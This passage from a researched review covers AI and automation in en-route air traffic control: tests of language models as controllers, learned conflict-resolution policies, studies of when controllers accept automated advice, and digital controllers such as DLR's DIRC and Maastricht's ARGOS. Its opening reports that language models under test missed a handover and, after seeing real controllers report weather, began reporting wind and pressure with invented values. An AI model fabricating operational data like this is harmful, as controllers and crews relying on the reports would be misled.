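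Stricter instructions did not help. Under the strictest set, models kept answering "Roger" and in one case missed a required handover to the next airport's controllers. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the handover correctly. But after seeing real controllers report the wind and air pressure, the models began to report them too, with invented values.

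Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current language models should stay outside the control loop, and their test supports this for models that work from the conversation alone. Without radar, traffic or weather data, the models often could not determine the right instruction, so the test gives little evidence about a model connected to a conflict probe. The test also didn't cover the newest models, since the grader was newer than the OpenAI models it graded.

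### What the simulations leave out

Most research on learned resolution uses much simpler traffic than a controller sees. Carvell and colleagues describe an influential 2019 study in which all aircraft flew at the same level and the program could only speed them up, slow them down or leave them alone. Other studies allowed only heading changes, or combined heading and speed changes but left out altitude. One study covered both horizontal and vertical manoeuvres, but only for a single pair of aircraft and with no other goals for the sector.

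Systems that leave out altitude omit much of the controller's job. Controllers have to bring aircraft up to cruising level and down again, meet agreed exit levels, and often solve conflicts by changing levels. Predictions are also least reliable for climbing aircraft. The Bluebird policy has the same gap so far, because its developers trained vertical control on one aircraft at a time and conflict avoidance on two aircraft at one level.

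Simulators often leave out uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' simulator, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so there is no wind error or pilot delay. The other aircraft fly straight at constant speed and never react. This makes them easy to predict, but it also makes the task harder, because a controller can usually move both aircraft in a real conflict. The policy's input also covers only the three nearest aircraft, and a fast one approaching head-on from further away may be more urgent.

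Researchers have good reasons to simplify their simulators. If training with two aircraft at one level takes 60 hours, a full sector may take far longer, and a simple test makes it easier to tell which part of a method works. But a success rate from a simplified simulator applies only to the traffic in it. A policy trained without strong winds or late turns may have learned to pass other aircraft with no margin, as in the 5-degree turn above, and the simulator would not penalise it.

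### Why a learned policy is harder to check

When a rule-based program such as Mallard gives a bad instruction, developers can find the rule that produced it and change that rule. The Bluebird policy is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units and about 5,200 adjustable numbers. Retraining it to correct one mistake can change its behaviour in other situations.

Testers cannot try every situation either. If they divided each of the policy's ten inputs into only ten ranges, they would have ten billion combinations to try. Describing ten aircraft the same way would take 130 inputs. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, give unpredictable behaviour as a reason to keep the final decision with the controller. Rules can also interact in unexpected ways, but the people who write them can at least examine the logic and search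 for cases that break it.

A learned policy may find useful combinations that are missing from a rule library, such as a small turn with a slight speed change. Most of its computation also happens during training, whereas a search program has to examine its options again each time the traffic changes. Li and colleagues' policy takes about 8 milliseconds to choose an action, even with its ten denoising steps.

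A separate safety check can combine some of these advantages. The policy proposes an instruction, and conventional software simulates it and rejects it if it leads to a loss of separation. Li and colleagues' program filters out only actions that the aircraft cannot perform or that break fixed procedures. It leaves in those that might reduce separation, so that the policy learns to avoid them. A check like Mallard's might have stopped some of the near collisions. But it would depend on the same uncertain predictions as any conflict probe, and it could only reject bad instructions. If earlier choices had left the aircraft without a safe option, the controller would have to solve the problem with less time.

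## Why controllers accept, change or reject automated advice

Up to automation level 2, a controller can reject any resolution the software proposes. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) writes that several attempts to introduce conflict-resolution tools failed because controllers refused them, and attributes their refusal partly to software that solves problems differently from the way controllers do.

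In the crossing example, turning either aircraft 10 degrees to the right leaves 7.5 miles between them. Both solutions are safe, and in both A passes behind B. But a controller who has already decided to turn A has to check a proposal to turn B from the beginning, with less than five minutes left. *Strategic conformance* is the degree to which software solves a problem the way the individual controller would. Westin expected controllers to accept advice more readily when conformance is high.

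### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers in the European MUFASA project used recordings because no program could imitate an individual controller well enough for their experiment. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland solved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenes. The researchers showed each scene four times, rotated and with new waypoint names so that the controllers would not recognise it.

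Two weeks later the controllers came back and used what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice repeated the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflicts, and the rest came from colleagues who had solved them differently but safely. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. The researchers had told them that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way.

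Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice that replayed their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice taken from colleagues. They responded to the replays in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for colleagues' solutions. They rejected 64 of the 256 replays, even though these were, as far as the researchers could tell, exactly what they had done themselves. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays.

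The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenes and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that time pressure led them to cut their evaluation short, in which case some of the measured acceptance was due to haste.

The setting was also artificial. The simulator ran at four times real speed, all aircraft flew at one level, and controllers could change only headings and speeds. They were fairly new to the job, with an average of 2.5 years' experience.

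### Inconsistency, prejudice or a poor display

Controllers might reject their own solutions when these are presented as automated advice because they solve the same conflict differently at different times, because they distrust advice from a machine, or because the display does not show why the advice makes sense. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

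As a test of consistency, each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand. Seven always steered one aircraft behind the other, four always steered one in front of the other, and three did each twice. The details varied much more, and only three controllers turned the same aircraft to the right every time.

Westin compared the solutions that controllers made by hand in all the experiments, including the Irish one. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not in details such as the direction and size of the turn. A replay copies one particular solution, so a controller who always passes behind, but moves aircraft A on one occasion and B on another, may be offered the B solution when they would have chosen A. In MUFASA, some of the "own" solutions were also averages of a controller's four attempts and not exact copies.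 Inconsistency is therefore the most plausible explanation for why controllers rejected a quarter of their "own" solutions, although Westin's comparison does not prove that it caused those rejections.

Controllers do not describe their own habits reliably. In the Swedish experiment, seven people consistently solved a conflict by taking aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody said they would take A behind B, and four said they would take B behind A.

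The test for prejudice against automation was inconclusive. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to a human controller or to automation. They accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the acceptance rate could not show whether the label mattered. In questionnaires, they rated the advice labelled as human as slightly safer and closer to their own solutions, and the advice labelled as automated as riskier.

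Two respondents also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One of those who commented "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. Perhaps they did not challenge the advice because the researchers had assured them it would work.

The nine trainees tested the display with each aircraft's solution space shown in one of two forms. One showed only the headings that were safe at the present speed, and the other showed every combination of heading and speed. The trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but said it made the advice easier to understand, and they accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. This difference is in the same direction as the one in MUFASA but is far too small to confirm that result.

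### The three kinds of advice in MAHALO

A replay needs a recording of the controller solving the same conflict, so it cannot work with live traffic. The MAHALO project tried to replace the recordings with learned models. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) describes trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Data from two were faulty, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

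Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenes shown six times each. In every scene, two aircraft at the same altitude were heading for exactly the same point, so that the geometry would not favour one solution. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice.

*Group advice* came from a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions. Its input was a picture of the solution space, and its output was one of 16 categories of turn, such as 11 to 15 degrees to the right. The researchers trained the Italian version on 720 solutions and the Swedish version on 1,296 solutions from both countries.

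The researchers planned to generate *personal advice* with the same kind of network, trained on one controller at a time. But 36 solutions per person were too few for the networks to learn reliably. The researchers instead looked for a consistent pattern in each controller's six solutions to a scene and based the personal advice on that. MAHALO therefore tested advice that resembled a controller's habits, but did not show that software can learn those habits. The resemblance was often weak, because most controllers varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left.

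*Optimised advice* came from a conventional method that treats other aircraft as repelling and the destination as attracting. A reinforcement-learning program adjusted how early the method acted and how much distance it left, to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible. Neither the method nor the program used data from controllers.

Four to six weeks after the first session, the same controllers supervised software that did the routine work in two of the scenes. When a conflict arose, the software proposed a new heading for one aircraft. The controller could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. The researchers combined each kind of advice with three amounts of explanation, and each controller worked through all nine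 resulting conditions in both scenes.

### No clear winner

The controllers rated their agreement with each proposal from 0 to 100. The results differed between countries and between scenes:

| Country and angle between the tracks | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
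| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised |

Personal advice never did better than both alternatives. In the first Italian scene, controllers preferred the optimised advice and changed it less. The distance between the aircraft in their final solutions differed from the advised distance by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advice. Controllers may have recognised a better solution than their own, or the personal advice may have been a poor copy of what they usually did; the data do not show which.

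Some of the confusion comes from the optimised advice, which differed between the two countries. The Italian version acted 20 seconds into the scene with a turn of about 15 degrees. The Swedish version waited 96 to 114 seconds and left more than 10 miles between the aircraft, twice the separation minimum. The learning program reached a different optimum in each country because the researchers had given it different options to choose from.

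Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers find personalised advice more acceptable and change it less. Their Swedish results give this some support, but their Italian results do not. The MUFASA result is stronger evidence that matching advice to the controller helps, because its replays were much closer to what the controllers had done.

### Why more explanation did not help

*Transparency* is the degree to which software shows the reasons for its output. MAHALO used three displays with different levels of transparency. The least transparent showed only a line for the advised heading, the next added the solution space with unsafe headings in red, and the most transparent also added a text giving the target distance. The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded to the advice. They tended to respond less well when given more explanation, which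 was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The text may have shown controllers exactly where they disagreed with the software. Suppose the software proposes turning aircraft B 15 degrees to the right, which leaves 9.8 miles of separation, and the controller usually leaves seven or eight. If the display shows only a line, the turn looks reasonable and the controller may accept it. If it also shows "9.8 miles", the controller can see that the detour is longer than necessary and may cut the turn to 10 degrees.

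The researchers split the controllers in each country into two halves by how close their usual distance was to the one in the optimised advice. In the second Italian scene, with the full explanation, the half whose preference was closer typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. In the second Swedish scene, both halves reduced the distance, typically by 1.05 miles for the half whose preference was closer and 3.24 miles for the other.

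These groups had only seven or nine people, and the researchers made 84 comparisons, one for each combination of seven measures, three amounts of explanation and four scenes. About four would reach significance by chance. Eleven did, and in ten of them the controllers with the closer preference responded more favourably. The preferred distance probably matters, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

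### Explanations when time is short

Two other European projects looked for better ways to explain advice. In one of them, ARTIMATION, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays on 21 people, as reported in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. About half of the participants were experienced, mostly instructors, and the rest were students near the end of their training. An optimiser solved each conflict by improving a population of candidate plans over many rounds. It scored the plans on how long conflicts lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many instructions were needed.

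The plainest display showed only the solution, with the instructions in order. A heat map added where each aircraft could and could not safely fly, based on all the plans the optimiser had tried. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment the controller could act. Participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, studied the advice for up to a minute, then drew the solution they would use.

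All the experienced controllers preferred the plain solution because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Overall, participants said they understood the plain solution better than the storyboard. The amount of explanation made no significant difference to trust, but students trusted the advice more than the experienced controllers did.

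The experienced controllers usually compared the advice with their own solution and assumed theirs was better. They also objected that the optimiser moved as few aircraft as possible, whereas they often move several a little so that no single flight bears the whole delay. Another controller was reluctant to accept someone else's solution for fear of being unable to recover quickly if it went wrong.

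Students were more likely to say that advice different from their own made them doubt themselves. Whether that doubt helps or harms depends on whether the student or the software is wrong. Most participants saw little use for advice on conflicts between two aircraft. They thought it might help with three or more, but they would have the least time to read an explanation in those cases. Hurter and colleagues therefore recommend using explanations mainly in training and in reviews after the event.

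In the TAPAS project, Spanish controllers reached a similar view in three days of more realistic simulation. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes a learned system that predicted conflicts up to ten minutes ahead in two high-altitude sectors around Madrid and ranked possible solutions. The display showed the facts of the conflict, such as when the aircraft would be closest and how far apart they would be, but did not explain how the system reached its ranking.

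The controllers wanted the system to show one solution by default and the point at which the aircraft should return to its route, with other solutions available on request. They asked for more detail during training, but lost interest in it once they understood the system's approach. They cared more about whether the advice worked than about the detail, and Valle and colleagues warn that trust built up over a long time can disappear after one bad failure.

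When the controllers disagreed with a proposed instruction, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. This impression comes from questionnaires, debriefings and observation, which are weaker evidence than a count of decisions, but it is consistent with the Swedish controllers who accepted advice they disagreed with. A controller may have good reason to accept a second-best solution, since rejecting the advice also takes time. But because controllers accept some advice they disagree with, an acceptance rate overstates how much they agree with it.

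### The FAA's trial of resolution advisories

*Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) tested resolution advisories in a detailed simulation of the controllers' working environment. Twelve certified controllers worked in teams of two on two busy high-altitude sectors from the Kansas City centre. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from 33% to 150% of the level at which the FAA's system warns that a sector may be too full. The advisories appeared on both controllers' displays, on the planner's only, or on neither. A controller who clicked on an aircraft's altitude, heading or speed got a menu with the software's preferred solution marked.

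The advisories did not change the controllers' workload or the time and distance that aircraft flew. Short-term alerts tended to be fewer with the advisories, which suggests that controllers solved some conflicts earlier. Controllers caused eight losses of separation in the experiment: four without advisories, three with them on the planner's display and one with them on both displays. These numbers are too small to show that the tool made traffic safer.

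All 12 controllers in the study by Hah and colleagues called the tool useful. They opened the menus more often when these contained advice, 27 times per run compared with 18 at the radar position and 33 compared with 21 at the planner's. But when the researchers wrote their report, they had not yet analysed whether the controllers followed the advice or only looked at it.

The controllers had clear reasons for rejecting some of the advice. American en-route controllers normally put eastbound flights at odd altitudes and westbound flights at even ones, so that opposing traffic stays apart even when no one is monitoring it. The software did not account for this rule and ranked wrong-way altitudes as the best solutions. In one recorded case, finding an acceptable altitude took the controller about 20 seconds.

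The software also sometimes turned an aircraft in front of crossing traffic. This may keep the required distance, but controllers prefer to send it behind, perhaps because they judge an aircraft's progress along its track less accurately than its position to the side.

Some participants in the FAA trial found the tool less useful when they were very busy, while the MUFASA controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic. The difference may be due to how much work each tool required. In MUFASA the advice appeared on its own and controllers could deal with it in one click. In the FAA trial they had to open a menu, read several options and choose one. Time pressure can therefore lead controllers to neglect a cumbersome tool and to approve advice from a convenient one too hastily. The controllers also said they needed at least a week of training, which they did not get.

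### Acceptance is not correctness

If the FAA's controllers had accepted every proposal, they would have put some aircraft at wrong-way altitudes. Their refusals were a safeguard, so a tool that led them to refuse fewer proposals would have been worse unless the software also improved.

Measuring only how often controllers accept automated advice can make a useful explanation look like a failure. Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are flawed. Without explanations, a controller accepts 81 good proposals and nine flawed ones, or 90% overall. With explanations, the controller still accepts 81 good proposals but only three flawed ones. The acceptance rate falls to 84%, but two-thirds fewer flawed instructions reach aircraft.

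After their own expectation proved wrong, the MAHALO researchers now argue that an explanation should help the controller decide whether a solution suits the situation, and should make poor advice less acceptable. Westin and colleagues had already cautioned, in the Swedish follow-up, that a well-designed explanation may win trust while concealing the software's errors. For example, a message that B will pass 9.8 miles from A sounds convincing even if the wind forecast used to calculate that distance is wrong.

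MUFASA, MAHALO and ARTIMATION all measured reactions to advice that was supposed to solve the conflict. Their results show what controllers like and what they change, but can't show whether an explanation helps a controller catch an unsafe instruction. Testing that would require including flawed proposals and counting separately how many good and bad ones controllers accepted.

### The case for and against personal advice

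The best argument for matching advice to the individual controller is that many conflicts have several safe solutions and no agreed best one. If turning aircraft A and turning aircraft B would both leave 7.5 miles of separation, there is little disadvantage in proposing the one the controller would have chosen. The controller can check that solution faster and knows how to continue if something changes.

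Advice that matches the controller's own way of solving a problem may also help when a centre introduces a tool. Controllers do not trust a tool until they have used it, and this lack of trust may keep them from using it. Westin suggests that such conformance is most valuable in this early period and for experts with settled habits.

But a model of a controller's habits includes the bad ones. Software fitted to a controller who habitually leaves little margin would propose turning aircraft B only 5 degrees to the right, which is too little if the crew responds late, and that controller would probably approve it because it looked familiar. A second opinion is useful largely because it sometimes differs from the first, and personalized advice differs less often.

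Westin also raises an ethical problem, because controllers may accept and trust a system that matches their style regardless of how well it performs. The follow-up paper proposes software that begins with the controller's own style and gradually moves towards better solutions as trust grows. This could work as training, but it would also use familiarity to get controllers to agree to solutions they might otherwise have questioned, so they should at least know that it is happening.

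Advice tailored to each controller could also complicate teamwork. A controller who takes over a sector has to understand what the previous one was doing and why, which is easier if everyone works in a similar way. Trainees have no settled style for the advice to match, and two ARTIMATION participants feared that students who used such tools too early would copy the software before developing their own style.

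A less ambitious option is to leave most of the solution to the optimiser and let controllers adjust one or two settings. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with the separation margin, the preference that stood out most clearly in MAHALO. A controller could then ask for seven miles instead of ten without a model trained on hundreds of past decisions. The provider could set a lower limit to rule out margins too small to allow for a pilot reacting late.

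## Dividing aircraft between a human and a digital controller

A digital controller is software that issues instructions to some of the aircraft in a sector while a person handles the rest. When software only proposes resolutions, the person has to read and judge each one, even if the advice is good. Delegating aircraft to the software saves that time. In the crossing example, if the software controls both aircraft, it can send B a 10-degree right turn by data link without asking the person. For those two aircraft, the person takes the supervisor's role from level 3 of the Master Plan, but still has to separate the others as usual.

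### One aircraft each

Conflicts between the two groups are harder to resolve. Suppose the human controls aircraft A and the software controls aircraft B. The human turns A 20 degrees left to pass ahead of B, which on its own would leave 6.5 miles between them. At the same time, the software turns B 10 degrees right to pass ahead of A, which on its own would leave 7.5 miles. With both turns, the aircraft pass 1.9 miles apart, closer than the 2.8 miles they would have had if neither had turned.

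Today's two-person team avoids this because only the executive controller talks to the pilots. A human and a digital controller need a rule for which of them moves an aircraft. The software could always move its own aircraft, but that aircraft may have no safe turn. The human could decide every mixed conflict, but then the software saves no work on those. Or one of them could take over both aircraft. Diedrich (2026) compared ways of returning aircraft from software to a human and discussed them with experts in *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a student report from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Diedrich recommends returning both aircraft in a conflict at the same time, and found no advantage in letting the human and the software share control of one aircraft.

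Mixed conflicts, between one of the human's aircraft and one of the software's, are common. If aircraft are assigned at random and the software controls half of them, about half of all conflicts will be mixed. If it controls 80%, about 32% will be mixed and only 4% will be between two of the human's aircraft, so most conflicts involving the human's aircraft will also involve the software's.

*Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation from August 2012. It covered five sectors of the Cleveland centre with about 50% more traffic than at the time. Half the aircraft had data link and the others needed radio instructions. Conflicts between an equipped and an unequipped aircraft made up 54% of the total, those between two equipped aircraft 29%, and those between two unequipped aircraft 17%.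 The controllers were responsible for both groups and could ask software for a solution, which they did in 22% of conflicts. They used 46% of the 258 solutions it displayed. If the software had controlled the equipped aircraft, more than half the conflicts would have needed a rule about which aircraft should move.

### Where to draw the line

The mix of human and digital control depends on how the centre divides the traffic. A prototype display from DLR has three settings for its digital controller, which divide traffic by area, by time or by aircraft.

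One way to divide aircraft by area is by altitude. DLR tried a boundary at flight level 365, or 36,500 feet, with the digital controller guiding everything above it. Cruising aircraft normally fly at whole thousands of feet, so the nearest ones on either side are at 36,000 and 37,000 feet, which satisfies the vertical separation minimum. Conflicts between the two controllers' aircraft arise only when an aircraft climbs or descends near the boundary, but those are the aircraft whose paths software predicts least accurately. Böhm and colleagues report that people who tried the idea generally liked the division but found it complicated and unnecessary in events that need quick action. For example, a crew that loses cabin pressure at 39,000 feet has to descend immediately through both controllers' airspace.

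Dividing by *aircraft* is more flexible. A controller could delegate flights that have data link and are crossing the sector in level flight, and keep the climbing ones. But the two groups would share altitudes and routes, and the controller would have to remember who is handling each aircraft. One of DLR's prototypes marked the software's aircraft in green to help with this.

Dividing by *time* avoids mixed conflicts inside the sector, because the software has all the traffic during certain hours, such as at night. The difficult times are the evening and morning changeovers and any night when something unusual happens. The saving is also limited, because one person can often handle a sector alone at night already.

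Dividing aircraft by *complexity* comes closest to what planners want, which is for software to do the routine work. However, complexity depends on the situation as well as the flight. A thunderstorm can turn two simple overflights into a difficult pair by forcing both onto the same detour. If the rule then returns them to the human controller, the extra aircraft arrive just as the sector becomes busy.

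Software could also control a *whole sector* next to sectors run by people. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which AI agents can do this. It covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, which combines its 32 basic sectors into 5 to 15 working sectors depending on traffic. The simulator can replay real traffic around the sectors that the agents control. With this division, human and digital controllers would only need to coordinate at sector boundaries, where controllers of neighbouring sectors already agree on the level, place and estimated time of each transfer. But the software would have to handle everything that happens inside its sector, including emergencies.

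### One controller with six tools

DLR planned to reach this kind of division in stages. In *The Automation Evolves* (2022), Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues proposed first giving the two-person team better tools, then having one controller do both jobs with more advanced tools, and finally adding a digital co-controller for the simpler tasks.

DLR tested the second stage in autumn 2023, in a simulation described in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025). Seven controllers from Germany and Austria, with an average of 8.6 years of experience, handled an unfamiliar sector over north-west Germany. Each controller worked both in a team and alone, at 40% and at 80% of the sector's declared capacity, so that each could serve as their own comparison.

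The single controller had six extra tools. One highlighted aircraft that would be in conflict within five minutes, another accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict, and a third suggested conflict-free routes. The other three showed a timeline of departures from the sector, shaded the busiest areas of the map and played sounds for events such as a new arrival. The researchers analysed 47 minutes of each one-hour run.

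| Measure | Team, 40% | Alone, 40% | Team, 80% | Alone, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation, all runs | 1 in 4 runs | 0 in 7 runs | 6 in 7 runs | 0 in 7 runs |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong level, per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Time the controller spent speaking on the radio | 395 seconds | 48 seconds | 608 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Fuel compared with the team | | +2.2% | | −1.2% |

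The single controllers did at least as well on safety as the teams, although Hunger and colleagues report that the difference in losses of separation was not statistically significant. Error rates were higher than they would be in a real centre, because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers made deliberate mistakes and did not point out the participants' mistakes. At 40% traffic, controllers working alone let slightly more aircraft leave at the wrong level. A planner might have noticed these errors, and the highlighting tool did not cover them.

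The main problem is that the trial changed both the number of controllers and how they communicated with aircraft. The teams relied mostly on the radio, while the single controllers could send common instructions to every aircraft by data link. The simulated pilots answered these about as quickly as they would have by voice, but in real operations a data link reply usually takes two minutes. The researchers call data link the main reason for the benefits. A team with the same data link might have done at least as well as the single controllers, so the trial does not show that removing the second controller made the sector safer.

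The workload results conflict. Controllers were prompted to rate their workload every three minutes, and the ratings were similar whether they worked alone or in pairs. Those working alone answered the prompt in 6.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 for those in pairs, perhaps because they were less busy or because the paired controllers were talking to each other. In the questionnaires from the same trial, controllers rated their workload slightly higher when they worked alone.

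The fuel results are hard to believe. At 80% traffic, aircraft under the single controllers flew 21 nautical miles (0.04%) less and used 4,010 kg less fuel, or about 190 kg per mile, many times what an airliner burns. At 40%, they flew two miles (0.01%) more and used 3,225 kg more fuel. Both differences in distance are too small to matter. Hunger and colleagues based the fuel comparison on sideways changes to the routes, so differences in altitude cannot explain the mismatch between fuel and distance. They suggest that the unequal number of runs may have affected the result at low traffic.

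The case for single-controller operation is therefore mainly about staffing. If two people can handle 60 flights an hour and one can handle 48, each controller handles 60% more. But Hunger and colleagues cite an estimate that a second controller raises a sector's capacity by 60%, which means that one person without new tools can already handle 62.5% of what a team can. By that estimate, the tools and data link raised that share to at least 80%.

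### How workload rises with traffic

DLR then tested twelve controllers, again alone and in teams, with traffic above 80% of declared capacity. Hunger and Materne report in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* that a 10% increase in traffic raised workload by an average of 14% for teams and 10% for single controllers. They take this as a sign that single-controller operation has considerable potential.

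These percentages depend on the starting point, so they are easy to misread. A 7-point rise on a 100-point workload scale would be 14% for a team that starts at 50 but only 10% for a single controller who starts at 70, even though the single controller has less capacity left. The controllers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, so their starting points may have been similar, but twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

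The single controllers, however, took significantly longer to answer the workload prompts, the opposite of the result in the first trial. This may mean that a single controller has little attention left for secondary tasks above 80% of capacity, even if the job still feels manageable. When Hunger and Materne presented the results in September 2025, they also suggested that a digital controller could allow further increases in traffic.

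### DIRC, the digital controller

Böhm and colleagues write that the large number of new tools had added to controllers' workload, and that DLR introduced the digital controller as a consequence. The digital controller was already the last stage of the 2022 plan, so the trial probably strengthened the case for it but was not where the idea came from. Their argument makes sense, because six tools give a single controller six more things to look at or listen to, while software that handles a flight completely can remove tasks without adding a display for each one.

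DLR calls its digital controller DIRC, originally short for Digital Interactive Radar Controller and in later papers Digital Interactive Reliable Controller. In Gerdes and colleagues' design, DIRC compares each aircraft's position with the planned path. If the difference is significant, it checks for conflicts and calculates a new path if necessary. It then turns that path into a list of timed instructions and sends each one to the aircraft when it is due. The human controller can see all the instructions but does not have to approve them.

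*Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) describes a second screen for this purpose. It lists the aircraft that DIRC controls and the instructions DIRC has sent, and lets the human take back any aircraft. In a separate area, DIRC can ask for approval or return an aircraft to the human. Each of these interrupts the controller, so how much work DIRC saves depends on how often it needs help.

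### The 125% figure

DLR's *Smarter Skies*, written for the Airspace World 2026 trade fair, reports that validation exercises of this arrangement with European controllers showed that traffic of up to 125% of declared capacity "could be handled safely and efficiently". DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (June 2026) gives the same result as up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. It was published at the end of a four-year project whose partners included the German and Austrian air traffic control providers.

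Neither announcement gives the number of controllers who took part, the length of the runs, the measures of safety or workload, the number of aircraft DIRC controlled, or any result for a comparison group. The phrase "up to" suggests that 125% was the highest load, not the average.

For a sector with a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour, 125% of capacity is 50 flights. If the human keeps 32 of them, the 80% of capacity that single controllers managed in the first trial, DIRC has to handle the other 18. This division is plausible, but supervising 18 aircraft also takes effort, and some of them will conflict with the human's 32.

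The most important omission is that DLR does not report how a human team, or a single controller with tools, coped with the same 125%. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show what DIRC contributes, because declared capacity includes a margin and experienced controllers can exceed it for a while in a simulator. In the FAA's trial of resolution advisories, for instance, teams worked well past the American system's overload warning.

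### What people noticed on the screen

In work published by DLR, Böhm and colleagues began by showing ten experts three designs for DIRC's interface at a workshop. One looked like the paper strips on which controllers used to record flights, one repeated the radar picture on a separate screen, and one communicated by voice. The researchers dropped the voice design because the sound disturbed controllers' concentration.

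Four controllers and six other experts then tried prototypes of the other two. Each participant looked at a still picture of the traffic, heard a tone, and dealt with a request from the digital controller on the second screen. They then looked back at the first picture and had to find what had changed. The three scenes were a conflict, an emergency and a more direct route.

Participants found 67% of the changes with the strip design and 63% with the separate radar picture, in a little under 14 seconds on average. The type of scene made more difference than the design. With the strips, participants found all the changes in the conflict scene, but only 44% in the emergency scene and 56% in the direct-route scene. With the separate picture, they found 88%, 63% and 38%, respectively.

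People missed about a third of the changes after looking away briefly, even though they were handling only one request. This suggests a risk in designs that require a controller to switch between the radar and a screen for the digital controller. But the test used still pictures and very few people, and did not measure how many changes they would have noticed without the interruption. The differences between the two designs are too small to show which is better.

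Participants rated the separate radar picture higher, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 5.5, and looked back and forth less often with it. However, they would have preferred to see the digital controller's information on the main radar display. They did not expect the digital controller to solve complex situations and preferred to guide the aircraft involved themselves.

### ARGOS at Maastricht

Maastricht's ARGOS prototype divides the work by traffic conditions. According to EUROCONTROL, it shows the controller all conflict-free solutions, proposes the best ones and can carry them out itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

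Diedrich describes three modes of ARGOS. In the first, ARGOS shows solutions and the controller chooses. In the second, it also handles simple traffic by data link once the controller has agreed to the action. In the third, it controls the aircraft without supervision, in sectors with little traffic and working data link on the ground and on board. The developers call these levels 3, 5 and 8, on an older European scale that differs from the Master Plan's levels 0 to 4.

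In the third mode, ARGOS chooses solutions that keep the traffic safe for a certain period if an aircraft loses data link or does not carry out an instruction within two minutes, so that the controller has time to step in. This resembles the NATS college's rule of ensuring separation. It should be fairly easy in light traffic, because several levels and headings are usually free, but such solutions may not exist in heavy traffic, which is a good reason to start at night.

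ARGOS was still a prototype in January 2026. Its night mode would bring the smallest gain in capacity, since sectors already have spare capacity at night. That mode could free controllers from some night shifts to work during the day, but it would not show whether software can share a busy sector with a person.

### NASA's simulations at two and three times the traffic

NASA tested what happens when software resolves every conflict. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) reports a simulator study at the agency's Ames Research Center with nine participants: four retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, four recently graduated pilots, and one student preparing for controller training.

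They handled two adjacent sectors with about 30 aircraft, roughly the traffic level at the time, then with 60 and 90. Doubling the number of aircraft roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict, and tripling it multiplies the pairs by about nine. Homola therefore designed the scenarios with about 8, 32 and 72 conflicts in 30 minutes, although one of the busiest had 61.

In one set of runs, the participants resolved conflicts by hand, using a tool for testing new routes. In a second set, they could ask software to propose a solution. In a third, the software resolved all the conflicts alone. It looked first for a sideways detour, then a climb, then a descent, and checked each for new conflicts before sending it. The table shows the average number of losses of separation in each run.

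| Traffic | By hand | With proposals on request | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 aircraft | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| About 60 aircraft | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| About 90 aircraft | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.5 |

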